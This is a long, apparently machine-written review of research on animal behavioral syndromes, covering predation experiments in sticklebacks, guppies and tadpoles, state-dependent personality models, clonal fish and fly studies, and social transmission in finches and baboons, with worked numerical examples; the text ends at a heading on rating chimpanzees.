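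Comparing two populations can't show that predators caused a difference between them, because the populations also differ in other ways. In *Behavioural syndromes differ predictably between 12 populations of three-spined stickleback* (2007), Niels Dingemanse, Jonathan Wright and colleagues treated each population as a single data point. They tested young fish for aggression, general activity, and exploration of new foods, new places and altered surroundings. These behaviours formed a syndrome only in large ponds with predatory fish, and the correlations between them were weak or absent in small ponds without predators.

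If the populations had diverged by chance, their syndromes should not match predation in this way. Dingemanse and colleagues concluded that selection probably favors the combination in ponds with predators. However, those ponds were also larger, so food, crowding or hiding places could have contributed. The fish had also hatched in their own ponds, so the difference could come from growing up near predators rather than from inheritance.

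### What trout do to a group of sticklebacks

Alison Bell and Andrew Sih designed an experiment to distinguish between these possibilities, which they reported in *Exposure to predation generates personality in threespined sticklebacks* (2007). They measured boldness and aggression in sticklebacks and found no detectable correlation between them. They then exposed the fish to trout, which ate half of them. When they measured the survivors again, boldness and aggression were positively correlated.

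Because Bell and Sih had scored every fish before the trout arrived, they could estimate how much the deaths contributed to the correlation. If the survivors' old scores were already correlated, the trout had mostly eaten fish with mismatched scores. Any further increase in the correlation from the survivors' old scores to their new ones had to come from changes in living fish. The table illustrates this method with 100 invented fish.

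| | Bold, aggressive | Bold, peaceful | Shy, aggressive | Shy, peaceful | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All fish, before the trout | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| The 50 survivors, by their old scores | 17 | 8 | 8 | 17 | 0.36 |
| The same 50, by their new scores | 19 | 6 | 6 | 19 | 0.52 |

Here the deaths alone raise the correlation to 0.36, although no survivor has changed its behavior. Then two of the bold, peaceful survivors become aggressive and two of the shy, aggressive ones become peaceful. These changes raise the correlation to 0.52. Bell and Sih found that both processes contributed in the real fish.

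This is the most direct evidence that predators can create a syndrome, and it shows that they can do so within one generation. It doesn't show that the syndrome would reappear in the survivors' young, and the earlier calculation suggests that a correlation produced by deaths may mostly vanish when the survivors breed. The part of the correlation that came from experience may also be partly temporary, because a fish that is still frightened may hide more and fight less. The way sticklebacks respond to danger also evolved. Selection may have favored fish that learn to match their boldness to their aggression when predators appear, and in a safe pond these traits would look uncorrelated.

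### Breeding sticklebacks in safety and danger

Dingemanse, Van Der Plas and colleagues (2009), in *Individual experience and evolutionary history of predation affect expression of heritable variation*, reared families of sticklebacks from two populations, one with a history of predatory fish and one without. They exposed some of the young fish to predators. They then compared relatives to estimate each trait's additive genetic variance and its heritability, the share of the variation that is inherited.

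The fish population without predators generally had less genetic variance and lower heritability for personality traits, but not for body traits. Experience of predators raised the heritability of some behaviors and lowered that of others. For certain behaviors, it also changed the genetic variance, but only in the population without a history of predators.

These results suggest that a syndrome might also be missing from a safe pond because boldness and aggression vary less genetically there. Suppose that the two traits have a genetic correlation of 0.6 everywhere, because the same genes affect both, and that nothing else links them. If both have a heritability of 0.4, the raw correlation is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If heritability falls to 0.1, the raw correlation is 0.06, which few studies could distinguish from zero. A researcher might conclude that selection had separated the traits, even though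 the genetic link was intact. Selection by predators may have caused the difference in genetic variation, but that would not be correlational selection.

Dingemanse and colleagues also compared each trait's inheritance with and without predators. For most traits, the genetic correlation between the two environments was high, so families that were relatively bold in one were also relatively bold in the other. Predation that favors certain behavior during attacks can therefore change how the fish's descendants behave when no predator is near. The constraint hypothesis assumes this kind of carryover, although here it occurs within one trait. The experiment had only one population of each kind, and the researchers ask for replication before anyone attributes the differences to predation.

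A larger breeding study supports the view that genetic correlations differ between populations. Dingemanse, Barber and colleagues (2012), in *Quantitative genetics of behavioural reaction norms*, tested more than 1,000 sticklebacks with known relatives. They measured how much each fish initially explored a new place and how much this changed over the next few hours. Both had an inherited component, but the genetic correlation between them was positive in some populations and negative in others. The raw correlation did not reliably predict the genetic one. Comparisons based on raw correlations, like the 12-population study, can therefore show that syndromes differ, but not whether the underlying genetics differ.

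### When traits change separately

The constraint hypothesis also predicts that populations will change in several traits at once. Herczeg, Gonda and Merilä, in *Predation mediated population divergence in complex behaviour of nine-spined stickleback (Pungitius pungitius)*, tested this in a related species by comparing two marine populations with two from isolated ponds that had no predatory fish. They raised each fish to adulthood without exposure to predators or other sticklebacks.

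The pond fish were quicker to feed, bolder and more aggressive than the marine fish, yet Herczeg and colleagues found little evidence of a syndrome within any population. Pooling the pond and marine fish would produce a correlation between boldness and aggression, because pond fish score higher on both, but within a pond, boldness would be a poor predictor of aggression. The researchers conclude that selection changed each trait separately, and did so repeatedly in ponds.

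Their result is strong evidence against a tight genetic link that operates in every fish. It is weaker evidence against syndromes in wild populations, because the fish were reared without predators or companions and so lacked the experience that helped create the syndrome in Bell and Sih's experiment.

Three-spined sticklebacks have also changed in one trait without another. *Extensive Behavioural Divergence following Colonisation of the Freshwater Environment in Threespine Sticklebacks* compares lab-bred young fish of marine and freshwater origin, raised in the same conditions without parents or predators. The freshwater fish were more aggressive, more active in a familiar place and less sociable. To measure boldness, the researchers simulated an attack by a heron or a predatory fish (a sculpin) and timed how long each stickleback took to start feeding again. The two populations did not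 differ in this delay (p = 0.961). If one mechanism controlled both aggression and boldness, the more aggressive population should also have resumed feeding sooner.

The traits sometimes shift together. *Using an integrative approach to investigate the evolution of behaviour* describes young sticklebacks from a lake with little predation that were bolder, more active and more aggressive than others. This doesn't establish that selection favored the combination, because low predation may favor boldness for one reason and aggression for another.

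### Rivals from another species

Competitors, like predators, could make a combination of traits advantageous. In some Ontario lakes, brook sticklebacks share their shallow water with ninespine sticklebacks, which compete with them for food. In other lakes nearby, they live without ninespines. Peiman and Robinson asked whether fish that are aggressive toward their own species are also aggressive toward the other. Only two of the 273 earlier tests of aggression between species that they reviewed had checked for this link, though it may seem obvious, since a fish uses the same mouth and much the same brain in both kinds of fight.

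The researchers caught adults from six lakes, three with the rival and three without, and put each fish alone in a tub overnight. The next day they lowered in two clear cylinders at least four hours apart, one containing a brook stickleback and the other a ninespine stickleback, in either order. For ten minutes after the fish first approached, the researchers counted its bites, threats and visits to the cylinder and timed how long it faced the intruder. Of 332 fish, 150 responded to both intruders.

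Peiman and Robinson reduced these measurements to aggression, sociability and activity. The correlations for aggression and activity differed from lake to lake, but the differences did not match the presence of the rival, the ninespine stickleback. Some of these correlations were present where the fish had never met the rival, so selection by it could not have produced them, and a shared mechanism is a reasonable explanation. The correlation for sociability did match the rival's presence. Fish that spent more time near their own species also spent more time near the other species in all the lakes with the rival, but rarely in the lakes without it.

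The same experiment thus supports the constraint hypothesis for aggression and the adaptive hypothesis for sociability. Each fish met each intruder only once, usually on the same day, so its temporary state could have affected both scores. But that would have happened in all six lakes, so it doesn't readily explain why sociability was linked only in the lakes with both species. A more serious limitation is that the experiment covered only three lakes of each kind, and lakes with an additional species may differ in other ways.

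### Predation experiments with guppies and tadpoles

To isolate the effect of predators, Mitchell, Beckmann and Biro, in *Predation as a driver of behavioural variation and trait integration*, set up six ponds of guppies and mixed the fish between them so that the populations started out alike. They added a predatory fish, the jaguar guapote, to three of the ponds. Every six months they removed guppies from the other three so that crowding would be similar in all six. After two and a half years, up to ten overlapping generations, they took 40 males from each pond and tested them daily for up to 20 days.

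The predators had been eating guppies, since they gained 60 percent in weight over the first year, but the guppies' average behavior hardly changed. The correlations between behaviors changed slightly. In ponds with predators, males that swam nearer the surface were slower to feed, and the positive link between swimming high and being active was weaker than in the other ponds. Predators strengthened one association and weakened another, so it is hard to say they created a syndrome. The males came straight from the ponds, so these changes could reflect experience as well as selection. The researchers didn't test aggression, the trait at the center of the stickleback work.

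McPherson, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Predation risk shapes among- and within-individual variation in behavior*, studied wild poison frog tadpoles in French Guiana. Only some of the tadpoles' pools contained dragonfly larvae, which eat them. The researchers tested 217 tadpoles up to four times each, measuring how far they moved in a new dish and how long they took to leave a shelter.

Among tadpoles from pools without predators, those that moved more also emerged sooner, which is a syndrome. Tadpoles from pools with predators showed no significant correlation between the two behaviors, but the researchers had only 48 of them, compared with 169 from pools without predators. When they compared the two correlations directly, they found no difference, so the study is weak evidence for the reverse of the stickleback pattern. Tadpoles exposed to predators did move less, emerge later in their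 first trial, and differ more from one another.

A correlation that is significant in one group but not in another does not by itself show that the groups differ, especially when one group is smaller. Reports that a syndrome exists in one population but not another need the same caution, so the 12-population comparison deserves more weight than comparisons of two. These studies make it unlikely that boldness and aggression must go together in every fish. It is less clear whether predators usually produce the syndrome, because the best-replicated experiment found only small changes.

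### Animals with more to lose

The stickleback studies show where a combination of traits may be advantageous, but they don't explain why predation would favor fish that are either both bold and aggressive or neither. One set of explanations is based on an animal's state, meaning anything about its body or situation that affects what it stands to gain or lose by a behavior, such as its size, its energy reserves or the number of young it can still expect to have. Because one state can affect many decisions, animals in different states may differ in several behaviors at once.

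Wolf, van Doorn and colleagues (2007) built the best-known model of this kind in *Life-history trade-offs favour the evolution of animal personalities*. Each animal in the model can breed in two successive years. In the first year, it explores its surroundings either thoroughly or superficially. Thorough exploration takes time and energy, so the animal has fewer young that year, but it helps the animal find better resources for the next. Before the second year, the animal faces dangerous decisions, such as how to respond to a predator and whether to escalate a fight over food.

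Both kinds of explorer persist because each kind's advantage shrinks as that kind becomes more common. If every animal explored thoroughly, the best places would be so crowded that a superficial explorer, with its larger first brood, would do better. If nearly all explored superficially, the few thorough explorers would have the best places to themselves. Biologists call this negative frequency-dependent selection.

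The animals then differ in what they stand to lose. Let b be the number of extra young that a risky act brings, m the chance that it kills the animal, and F the number of young the animal can expect in the future. The act pays if

b > m × F

Suppose thorough explorers can expect 4 young next year and superficial explorers 2. Feeding close to a predator brings 0.3 extra young and carries a 10 percent chance of death. Its net value is 0.3 − 0.1 × 4 = −0.1 for a thorough explorer and 0.3 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.1 for a superficial one. Fighting a rival brings 0.6 extra young and carries a 20 percent chance of death, so its net value is −0.2 for a thorough explorer and 0.2 for a superficial one. Superficial explorers should therefore do both, and thorough explorers should do neither. The population will have a syndrome of boldness and aggression, even though the only link between the two behaviors is how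 many young each animal can expect next year.

The argument applies to any dangerous act, so it is more general than an explanation based on a particular predator or hormone. According to National Geographic's *The evolution of animal personalities*, a version of the model in which many genes affect behavior produced a continuous range of personalities instead of two types. Wolf and colleagues also showed mathematically that the result holds for a broad range of numerical assumptions. Critics replied that the split into two types depends on how steeply exploration reduces the number of young an animal has in its first year. If the assumed reduction is wrong, the population may settle on one level of exploration, with no differences in future prospects.

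People often reason in the same way, for instance when they assume that someone with small children will take fewer risks than someone without. Stories and advice link caution to having more to lose, whether or not the link holds for any given animal. A language model could learn this link from text even though it has no offspring to protect.

### The objection from gained assets

McElreath, Luttbeg and colleagues (2007) objected that differences in future prospects may not last. A bold animal that survives its risks gains food or territory, so it has more to lose and should become more cautious. A cautious animal misses those gains, so it has less to lose and should become bolder. Over a long life, this negative feedback would erase the differences between them.

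The table continues the example, again with invented numbers. The risky act is still feeding near a predator for 0.3 extra young.

| | Young expected in future | Chance of death | Net value of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first: bold animal | 2 | 10% | 0.10 |
| At first: cautious animal | 4 | 10% | −0.10 |
| Later: previously bold animal | 3.5 | 10% | −0.05 |
| Later: previously cautious animal | 2.5 | 10% | 0.05 |
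| Later, if strength gives safety: previously bold animal | 3.5 | 5% | 0.125 |
| Later, if strength gives safety: previously cautious animal | 2.5 | 15% | −0.075 |

In the middle rows, the animals have switched roles. Each still follows the rule, but the difference in their behavior has not lasted, so a researcher who tested them in both periods would find little personality. In the last two rows, the food that the bold animal won has made it larger and faster and reduced its risk of death, so it gains by staying bold. The underfed animal has become so vulnerable that it should stay hidden. This is positive feedback, in which behavior strengthens the state that caused it.

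McElreath and colleagues themselves suggested that positive feedback could maintain the differences, and called for a single framework to compare both kinds of feedback. Wolf and colleagues replied that they had modeled a short life to keep the analysis manageable. They accepted that the limits of the model still had to be worked out, but maintained that their argument also applies to long-lived animals. Their reply is reasonable for animals whose prospects depend on something hard to change, such as an early commitment to breed late. It is less convincing when those prospects depend on a state such as fat reserves, which can change within days.

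Positive feedback also reverses the prediction that animals with the most to lose will take the fewest risks, and animals in good condition may instead take the most. The feeding experiments that Moran and colleagues combined fit the original prediction on average, but they do not show what happens when an early advantage builds up over a lifetime.

Dingemanse and Wolf also review models that start from other states. In a model of two animals that feed together, the one with lower reserves leaves the refuge first and returns last, and feedback maintains the difference for a while. In another model, large animals are harder for predators to catch, so they always feed after a warning sign, while small ones always flee and those in between respond to the sign. A population could therefore contain consistently bold, consistently shy and flexible animals even if all of them judge the danger correctly.

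In their review, Dingemanse and Wolf recommend changing an animal's state and checking whether its behavior also changes. They warn that finding no change would not refute a model, since the link between state and behavior might form early in life or be genetic. Few researchers had run such tests by 2010. They also cite, as support for the Wolf model, a study in which animals with higher expected future reproduction were bolder. As worded, this is the opposite of what the model predicts, so either the sentence is misworded or the study is evidence against the model.

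### Why the types persist

To maintain a syndrome, selection must also maintain the differences between animals. In *The Evolution of Animal Personalities*, Wolf, van Doorn and colleagues discuss fruit fly larvae as an example of frequency dependence. Whether a larva roams widely for food or stays put depends largely on one gene, and each version of the gene does best when it is rare.

Differences between places can also preserve both types. Bluegill sunfish use different feeding techniques in open water and near the shore. The fish usually choose the habitat that suits their technique, but not always, so both types occur in each habitat.

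Conditions that change over time do not by themselves preserve genetic differences if all the animals in a generation face the same conditions, generations do not overlap, and the animals can't adjust perfectly. The type that leaves more descendants over the long run eventually replaces the other. This is a problem for coping-style theory, which relies on changing conditions to preserve both proactive and reactive animals. The theory needs another factor as well, such as overlapping generations or conditions that differ between places.

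### Fast and slow lives

The pace-of-life hypothesis extends the trade-off between present and future to the whole animal. Some animals grow quickly, breed early and die young, while others grow slowly, breed late and live longer. Under the hypothesis, fast-living animals should also have high metabolic rates and be bold, active and aggressive, because behavior that brings in food now is worth more to an animal with a short future. If this is right, boldness and aggression go together because both suit a fast life.

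In *Paceless life?* (2018), Raphaël Royauté, Monica Anderson Berdal and colleagues combined published studies to test whether behavior, physiology and life history vary together in the predicted directions. They found little general support for the prediction. This is a problem for the hypothesis as a universal explanation of syndromes, because if pace of life hardly predicts boldness or aggression, it can't produce much of the correlation between them.

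The average may hide cases in which the hypothesis is right. The predicted links may exist in populations under steady predation but not in those that face little danger, and pooling the two would make the links look weaker. Differences in food can also hide a real trade-off. Suppose one fish has 10 units of energy and uses 6 for growth and 4 for maintaining its body, while a better-fed fish has 20 and uses 8 for growth and 12 for maintenance. The poorly fed fish has the faster strategy because it puts 60 percent of its energy into growth, compared with 40 percent for the other. Yet the well-fed fish grows faster and is also likely to live longer, so a researcher who compared only growth and lifespan would conclude that there was no trade-off. To test the hypothesis fairly, researchers would need to raise animals on the same amount of food, or measure how much each one gets, before comparing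 the animals' behavior.

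## Individual experience, chance and social learning

Most of the causes described so far depend at least partly on inherited differences, which researchers can remove by studying genetically identical animals. If these animals still differ in lasting ways, experience or chance must be responsible, and a syndrome could in principle form without any genetic correlation.

### Genetically identical fish

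All Amazon mollies, a species of small freshwater fish, are female. A female must mate with a male of a related species for her eggs to develop, but her offspring don't inherit his DNA, so they are clones of her and one another. The young need no parental care, so a researcher can separate them on the day they are born.

In *Behavioural individuality in clonal fish arises despite near-identical rearing conditions*, Bierbach, Laskowski and Wolf (2017) took 12 newborns from each of eight broods and split each brood between three treatments. In one treatment, a sponge divided the tank into four compartments, letting water through but keeping the fish from ever seeing or touching one another. In the other two, four sisters swam together for 7 or 28 days before the researchers put in the sponge. When the fish were seven weeks old, the researchers put each one alone in a round arena four times,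 on alternate days, and used software to measure how far it swam in five minutes.

Lasting differences between individuals accounted for about 30 percent of the variation, even among fish that had lived apart since birth. This is not far below the average repeatability in the earlier meta-analyses, which mostly cover animals that differ genetically. Living with sisters had no detectable effect. The researchers had thought it might, because companions can make animals less alike, when some become dominant and others subordinate, or more alike, when they copy one another. But with only about 31 fish in each treatment, the study could have missed a moderate effect.

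In *Author Correction*, Bierbach, Laskowski and Wolf (2026) report that they had matched body sizes to the wrong fish, an error that commenters on the website PubPeer noticed. After they corrected the sizes, smaller fish turned out to be slightly more active, but the main results did not change.

To find out when the differences begin, Laskowski, Bierbach and colleagues (2022), in *The emergence and development of behavioral individuality in clonal fish*, put newborn mollies in separate compartments and photographed them every three seconds, 11 hours a day, for 70 days. They got complete records for 26 fish. On the first day, swimming speed had a repeatability of 0.65 from one hour to the next. This alone could reflect a state that lasted all day, such as stress from the move to a new tank, but the fish that swam faster in their first week also tended to swim faster in their tenth.

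The fish also grew more different as they aged. The researchers interpret this as positive feedback, perhaps because active fish find more food. They suspect that the initial differences arose before birth, from what the mother supplied to the egg, from chemical marks that affect how a fish uses its genes, or from random events in the embryo. They can't rule out small differences in the fish's experiences in the hours between birth and the move.

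These experiments show that lasting differences in behavior don't require genetic differences. A syndrome involves at least two behaviors, though, and the 2017 experiment measured only distance. The 2022 experiment also recorded how much of the time each fish moved, how much its speed varied and how far it stayed from the walls. Speed was tightly correlated with most of these measures, but the researchers calculated all of them from the same tracked positions, so the correlations are weak evidence that separate traits cluster.

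In *Born This Way* (2026), Gallagher, Perkes and colleagues filmed 107 mollies from 13 mothers for the first four weeks of life, measuring their swimming speed and time spent near a shelter. Some of the fish lived in water from a tank with a predatory fish, which the researchers fed a small molly twice a week so that the water also carried chemical alarm signals. On average, these fish swam more slowly and stayed nearer the shelter than fish in clean water, but they differed from one another just as much.

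The two behaviors varied for different reasons:

| Source of variation | Swimming speed | Time near the shelter |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between mothers | 66% | 2% |
| Differences between young of the same mother | 6% | 27% |
| Changes within one fish | 28% | 71% |

This limits how strongly speed and shelter use can be linked. About 92 percent of the lasting variation in speed comes from differences between mothers, compared with 7 percent for shelter use. Suppose that the mothers' effects on the two behaviors were perfectly correlated, and the remaining individual differences were too. The among-individual correlation could still not exceed

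√(0.92 × 0.07) + √(0.08 × 0.93) = 0.53

The real correlation is probably well below this limit. The limit is approximate, because the mothers' share of the variation in speed could be anywhere from 37 to 89 percent.

The mothers' own speed did not predict that of their young. Gallagher and colleagues suggest that mothers differed in the nutrients or hormones they passed on. The 2022 experiment found no effect of the mother, but it had only about three fish per mother, too few to reliably separate a mother's effect from differences between individuals.

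### Do chance differences form clusters?

Chance events could produce a broad cluster if they altered something many behaviors share, such as a brain circuit or the energy supply. If they altered the circuits for different behaviors separately, the behaviors would vary independently.

Werkhoven, Bravin and colleagues (2021), in *The structure of behavioral variation within a genotype*, studied this in fruit flies from a strain so inbred that they found only about 75 single-letter DNA differences across the whole population. Each fly went through ten tests over 13 days, which gave up to 121 measurements per fly, such as how fast it walked, whether it rested in light or shade, how it responded to an unpleasant smell, and how often it turned left in a Y-shaped maze. The researchers ran the series twice and combined data from 382 flies, using a statistical method to fill in missing values.

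They then looked for principal components, the combinations of measurements along which the flies differed most. If a few broad traits accounted for the flies' behavior, the first components would capture most of the variation. The first three captured 9.3, 6.9 and 5.8 percent, and 22 components were statistically significant. For comparison, if every pair of the 121 measurements had a correlation of 0.2, the corrected average from the 2012 meta-analysis of vertebrates, the first component would capture

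(1 + 120 × 0.2) / 121 = 21 percent

The flies' behavior was therefore less unified than that, even though 57 of the measurements were different ways of recording activity.

Behaviors that seem to belong together sometimes varied independently. The researchers had expected five measures of how irregularly a fly spaces its turns to form one group, but they varied along five separate dimensions. To find correlations they had not expected, the researchers condensed each group of similar measurements into its significant components, which left 38 measures. Among these, 176 pairs were significantly correlated, but the researchers estimated that 38 percent of such findings, or about 67 pairs, would be false positives. The flies also did not fall into distinct types.

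Some small clusters did appear. In high-speed video, flies that spent more time grooming their eyes also made more of the other movements at the front of the body. The activity of genes for cellular respiration, which releases energy in cells, helped predict 11 of 97 behavioral measures. This is some support for the idea that energy use affects several behaviors, though far from all of them.

When the researchers repeated the tests on 192 genetically varied flies, they again found many independent dimensions and no types, but mostly different pairs of behaviors went together. Across all pairs, the correlations in the inbred flies correlated only weakly with those in the varied flies (coefficient 0.11). Genetic variety therefore changed which behaviors were linked but did not make the links much broader, although the varied flies also came from different ancestral strains.

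Werkhoven and colleagues warn that imprecise measurement could make related behaviors look independent. The flies also took the tests alone, so the experiment didn't measure aggression. It is good evidence that chance mostly produces small, scattered clusters in a fly's movements and reactions to its surroundings, but it can't rule out a link between boldness and fighting.

Early differences also don't have to last. *Drift in individual behavioral phenotype as a strategy for unpredictable worlds* describes flies whose preference for turning left or right shifted over days, at a rate that depended on their genes. *Learning is a fundamental source of individuality* finds that simulated flies match real ones best when the model includes both random experience before the task and learning during it.

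### Training guppies to fear a predator

Experience can change how strongly two behaviors are correlated, as it did in sticklebacks hunted by trout. This can happen only if individuals respond differently, because training that made every fish shyer by the same amount would not change the correlations.

Smith and Blumstein (2012), in *Structural consistency of behavioural syndromes*, tested this in 37 male guppies that already had a syndrome. They scored boldness by how a fish behaved near a life-sized model of a predatory fish, activity by how it moved around an empty tank, and exploration by how it approached a bright pink soap dish. The guppies then had six training sessions over three days. For about half of them, the researchers lowered the model into the tank for three seconds and then chased the fish with a net for 30 seconds. The others were also exposed to the model and the net,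 but at least 90 minutes apart.

Both groups became shyer toward the model by similar amounts, so the guppies had apparently not learned that the model predicted the net. Smith and Blumstein therefore combined the groups. The fish took an average of 197 seconds to approach the model, up from 134. Their activity and exploration hardly changed. The table gives the correlations, with 95 percent confidence intervals calculated from the sample size.

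| Pair | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Boldness and activity | 0.383 (0.07 to 0.63) | 0.080 (−0.25 to 0.39) |
| Boldness and exploration | 0.363 (0.04 to 0.61) | 0.131 (−0.20 to 0.44) |
| Activity and exploration | 0.505 (0.22 to 0.71) | 0.460 (0.16 to 0.68) |

Smith and Blumstein conclude that boldness became less correlated with the other two traits because some fish responded to the training more than others, which changed their order from boldest to shyest. The evidence for this explanation is weak, though it may well be right. The intervals around the correlations before and after training overlap so much that the fall could be due to chance. The fish's order in boldness was also about as stable as their order in exploration (rank correlations of 0.322 and 0.336), although only the second was statistically significant. All the guppies were trained, so time alone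 might have weakened the correlations, but the researchers argue that time should then have altered the other behaviors too.

If the result holds, threats from predators linked boldness to aggression in the sticklebacks but broke the link between boldness and activity in the guppies. Smith and Blumstein note that their guppies descended from a population with few predators, and they suspect that such populations have less rigid syndromes. Guppies from a river with many predators might have become less active and exploratory as they became shyer.

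### Animal culture

Animals can also learn behavior from one another. In *A Pacific Culture among Wild Baboons*, Sapolsky and Share (2004) define culture as behavior that is shared by a population but not necessarily by the rest of its species, doesn't depend on genes or ecology, and outlasts the individuals who started it. This definition doesn't require language or deliberate teaching.

Most known examples of social learning concern tools, food or communication. Chimpanzee groups across Africa differ in 39 behaviors, including how they use tools, groom and court. These are mostly separate customs, and knowing that a group cracks nuts with stones doesn't tell us whether its members are bold or generous.

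Even a famous custom can be hard to attribute to social learning. On the Japanese island of Koshima, a young macaque named Imo began dipping sandy sweet potatoes in water before eating them, and over the years others in her troop did the same. Critics thought the habit spread too slowly for the monkeys to have learned it by watching. *In-Group Conformity Sustains Different Foraging Traditions in Capuchin Monkeys (Cebus apella)* attributes the slow spread to macaques' intolerance of one another, which gave most of them few chances to watch.

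Human culture also accumulates improvements over generations. Claidière, Smith and colleagues (2014) write in *Cultural evolution of systematically structured behaviour in a non-human primate* that animal culture often doesn't. But according to *The evolution of the concepts of 'primate culture' in Western science*, several researchers now argue that some primates have simple forms of cumulative culture, such as potato-washing.

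### Finches raised by foster parents

Animals may pass on personality traits, as well as customs, without genes. In *Environmental transmission of a personality trait*, Schuett, Dall and colleagues (2013) scored captive zebra finches for exploration of a new environment, let them breed, and gave their young to other pairs to raise. The researchers then tested the young as adults. The young resembled their foster parents in exploration and did not detectably resemble their genetic parents. The reverse was true of body size, so the method could detect genetic inheritance.

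Van Oers found the opposite in great tits, whose chicks resembled their biological parents in exploration. The species may differ. It may also matter that van Oers bred from extreme birds, which makes genetic effects easier to see.

The finch result doesn't show that the chicks copied what they saw. A foster parent that explores a lot may also bring more food, and food can affect a chick's temperament. *Parental food provisioning is related to nestling stress response* found that the nest in which a wild great tit grew up affected its response to handling, which predicts later exploration. The effect depended on how many caterpillars the parents delivered. Competition between chicks could matter too. *Nestling activity levels during begging behaviour predicts activity level and body mass* suggests that zebra finches that have to beg hard in the nest stay more active as adults.

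Schuett and colleagues found no effect on exploration of brood size, hatching order or whether one parent or two raised the chicks. But Mainwaring and Hartley (2013), in *Hatching asynchrony and offspring sex influence the subsequent exploratory behaviour*, found that exploration in zebra finches depended on how far apart in time the eggs hatched. *Growing up in a crowd* reports that in a different species, which nests in colonies, chicks raised where nests were sparse explored more than chicks raised in crowded areas. To separate copying from care, researchers would have to give all the chicks the same food and let only some of them watch an exploratory adult.

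The experiment followed one trait. *Genes, social transmission, but not maternal effects influence responses* also follows one trait, how wild Japanese macaques react to new objects and foods, and attributes the differences to both genes and social transmission.

### The baboon troop

Forest Troop, a group of Kenyan baboons studied by Sapolsky and Share, is the best-known case in which several social behaviors seem to have spread together. In the early 1980s, seven of its males began taking food from a tourist lodge's garbage pit, where they had to compete with a neighboring troop. They were more aggressive than the eight males who stayed away, but no higher in rank. Between 1983 and 1986, tuberculosis from infected meat killed all seven and no one else in the troop. The surviving males were unusually unaggressive, and the troop's ratio of females to males had more than doubled.

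Male baboons leave their birth troop at adolescence. By 1993, every adult male in Forest Troop had arrived after 1986, so none had belonged to the troop during the outbreak. Sapolsky and Share compared the troop in 1993–96 with the same troop before the outbreak and with Talek Troop, about 50 kilometers away.

The later males had a similar overall rate of aggression, but they were less likely to attack females or males far below them in rank. They also spent more time grooming with females than Talek males did. Low-ranking males did not have the raised stress hormones that low-ranking males had before the outbreak. A drug that provokes anxiety had no effect on them, although it made low-ranking Talek males more anxious.

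Genes are unlikely to explain the newcomers' behavior, because these males came from several surrounding troops. Sapolsky and Share considered four other explanations. Residents might reward newcomers for good behavior or punish them for bad. Newcomers might copy the resident males. Friendly treatment might bring out a gentler side that most males have. Or gentler males might choose to join this troop.

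The data covered five newcomers to Forest Troop and 12 in the comparison groups. Resident males treated newcomers much as males in the other groups did, and did not attack a newcomer more after he had been aggressive. Forest Troop females, however, groomed newcomers and presented to them (a friendly or sexual approach) sooner than females in the other groups did. This best fits the idea that friendly treatment makes males gentler, which could happen without any copying. But five newcomers are too few to exclude the other explanations.

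The sex ratio is a serious alternative explanation. With more females per male, males have less reason to fight over mates, so any troop with the same ratio might become as peaceful, whatever its history. Under Sapolsky and Share's definition, that peacefulness would not be culture. The females also make it less certain that the pattern outlasted its originators. None of them died in the outbreak, and some may still have been in the troop in the 1990s. If their friendliness maintained the pattern, it may not yet have passed to a new generation.

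We also do not know whether the males themselves had changed. Sapolsky and Share mention that when researchers moved female baboons into a group of another baboon species, the females adopted its different social structure within hours. A change that fast looks more like an adjustment to a new group than a change in personality. If a male from Forest Troop stayed gentle after moving to an ordinary troop, that would suggest he had acquired a lasting disposition.

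The baboons had a trait cluster in the broad sense, since grooming, tolerance and restraint toward females occurred together in one troop. This isn't a behavioral syndrome, because the comparison is between troop averages. It doesn't show whether the Forest Troop males who groomed most were also the most tolerant, and ten males are too few to find out.

*Peace Lessons from an Unlikely Source*, a commentary on the baboon paper, describes a clearer case of social inheritance. A young female macaque's future rank will almost certainly follow her mother's, because she learns which opponents her relatives will help her defeat. Experiments support this, since dominant females lose their positions when researchers remove their allies. However, the daughter inherits a position that depends on her family, and she may be no bolder or more aggressive by temperament than other females.

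### Testing whether a cluster can spread

No one has yet shown that animals can pass on a syndrome by social learning. Strong evidence exists only for the social learning of single behaviors. Several behaviors changed together in the baboon troop, which is suggestive, but this case has not been replicated.

A syndrome is harder to pass on than a single trait, because imperfect copying weakens the correlation. Suppose that exploration and aggression have a correlation of 0.5 among foster parents. Suppose also that a chick's score on each trait has a correlation of 0.4 with its foster parent's score, and that it picks up the two traits separately. Among the chicks, the correlation will be

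0.4 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.08

If those chicks raise the next generation in the same way, the correlation falls to about 0.01. So if animals copied a syndrome one trait at a time, it would disappear almost at once, much faster than a genetic correlation due to unlinked genes.

A chick has one or two foster parents to learn from, while a language model trains on descriptions of a great many people and can learn how often two traits occur together. It could therefore acquire the correlation itself, which no single parent can demonstrate.

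Researchers could test for cultural syndromes in finches by choosing foster parents with opposite combinations of traits. One group of chicks would grow up with foster parents that were either both exploratory and aggressive or neither. The other group would grow up with foster parents that were exploratory but peaceful, or aggressive but unexploratory. The chicks would come from the same genetic stock, receive the same food, and be tested several times for each trait as adults. If social learning can transmit a combination of traits, exploration and aggression should correlate positively in the first group and negatively in the second.

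If copying is as weak as in the example and the correlation among the foster parents in each group is perfect, the expected correlations among the chicks are 0.16 and −0.16. Researchers would need about 150 chicks in each group, each from a different nest, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

Researchers could then let the chicks raise further generations, as in Claidière and colleagues' baboon experiment, in which each animal copied the pattern that the previous one had produced on a touch screen. If the birds learned each trait separately, the correlations would fade as calculated. If the correlations persisted, either the birds would be learning the traits as a unit or the combination would have some benefit that kept the traits together.

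## Kindness, cruelty and dominance in animals

Most research on behavioral syndromes concerns risk, movement and fighting. People who speak of good or bad character usually mean whether someone helps, shares, comforts others and avoids harming them. The closest animal equivalent would be a syndrome in which individuals that help more also console and share more, and bully less. Animals could have such a syndrome without any idea of right and wrong, so "kind" and "cruel" here describe only the good or harm an animal's behavior does to others.

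The baboons of Forest Troop were more tolerant and quicker to groom than those of other troops, but a difference between troops doesn't show whether the more tolerant individuals also groom more. Evidence about individuals comes mainly from captive chimpanzees, whose keepers know them well enough to rate them on dozens of traits.

### Rating chimpanzees

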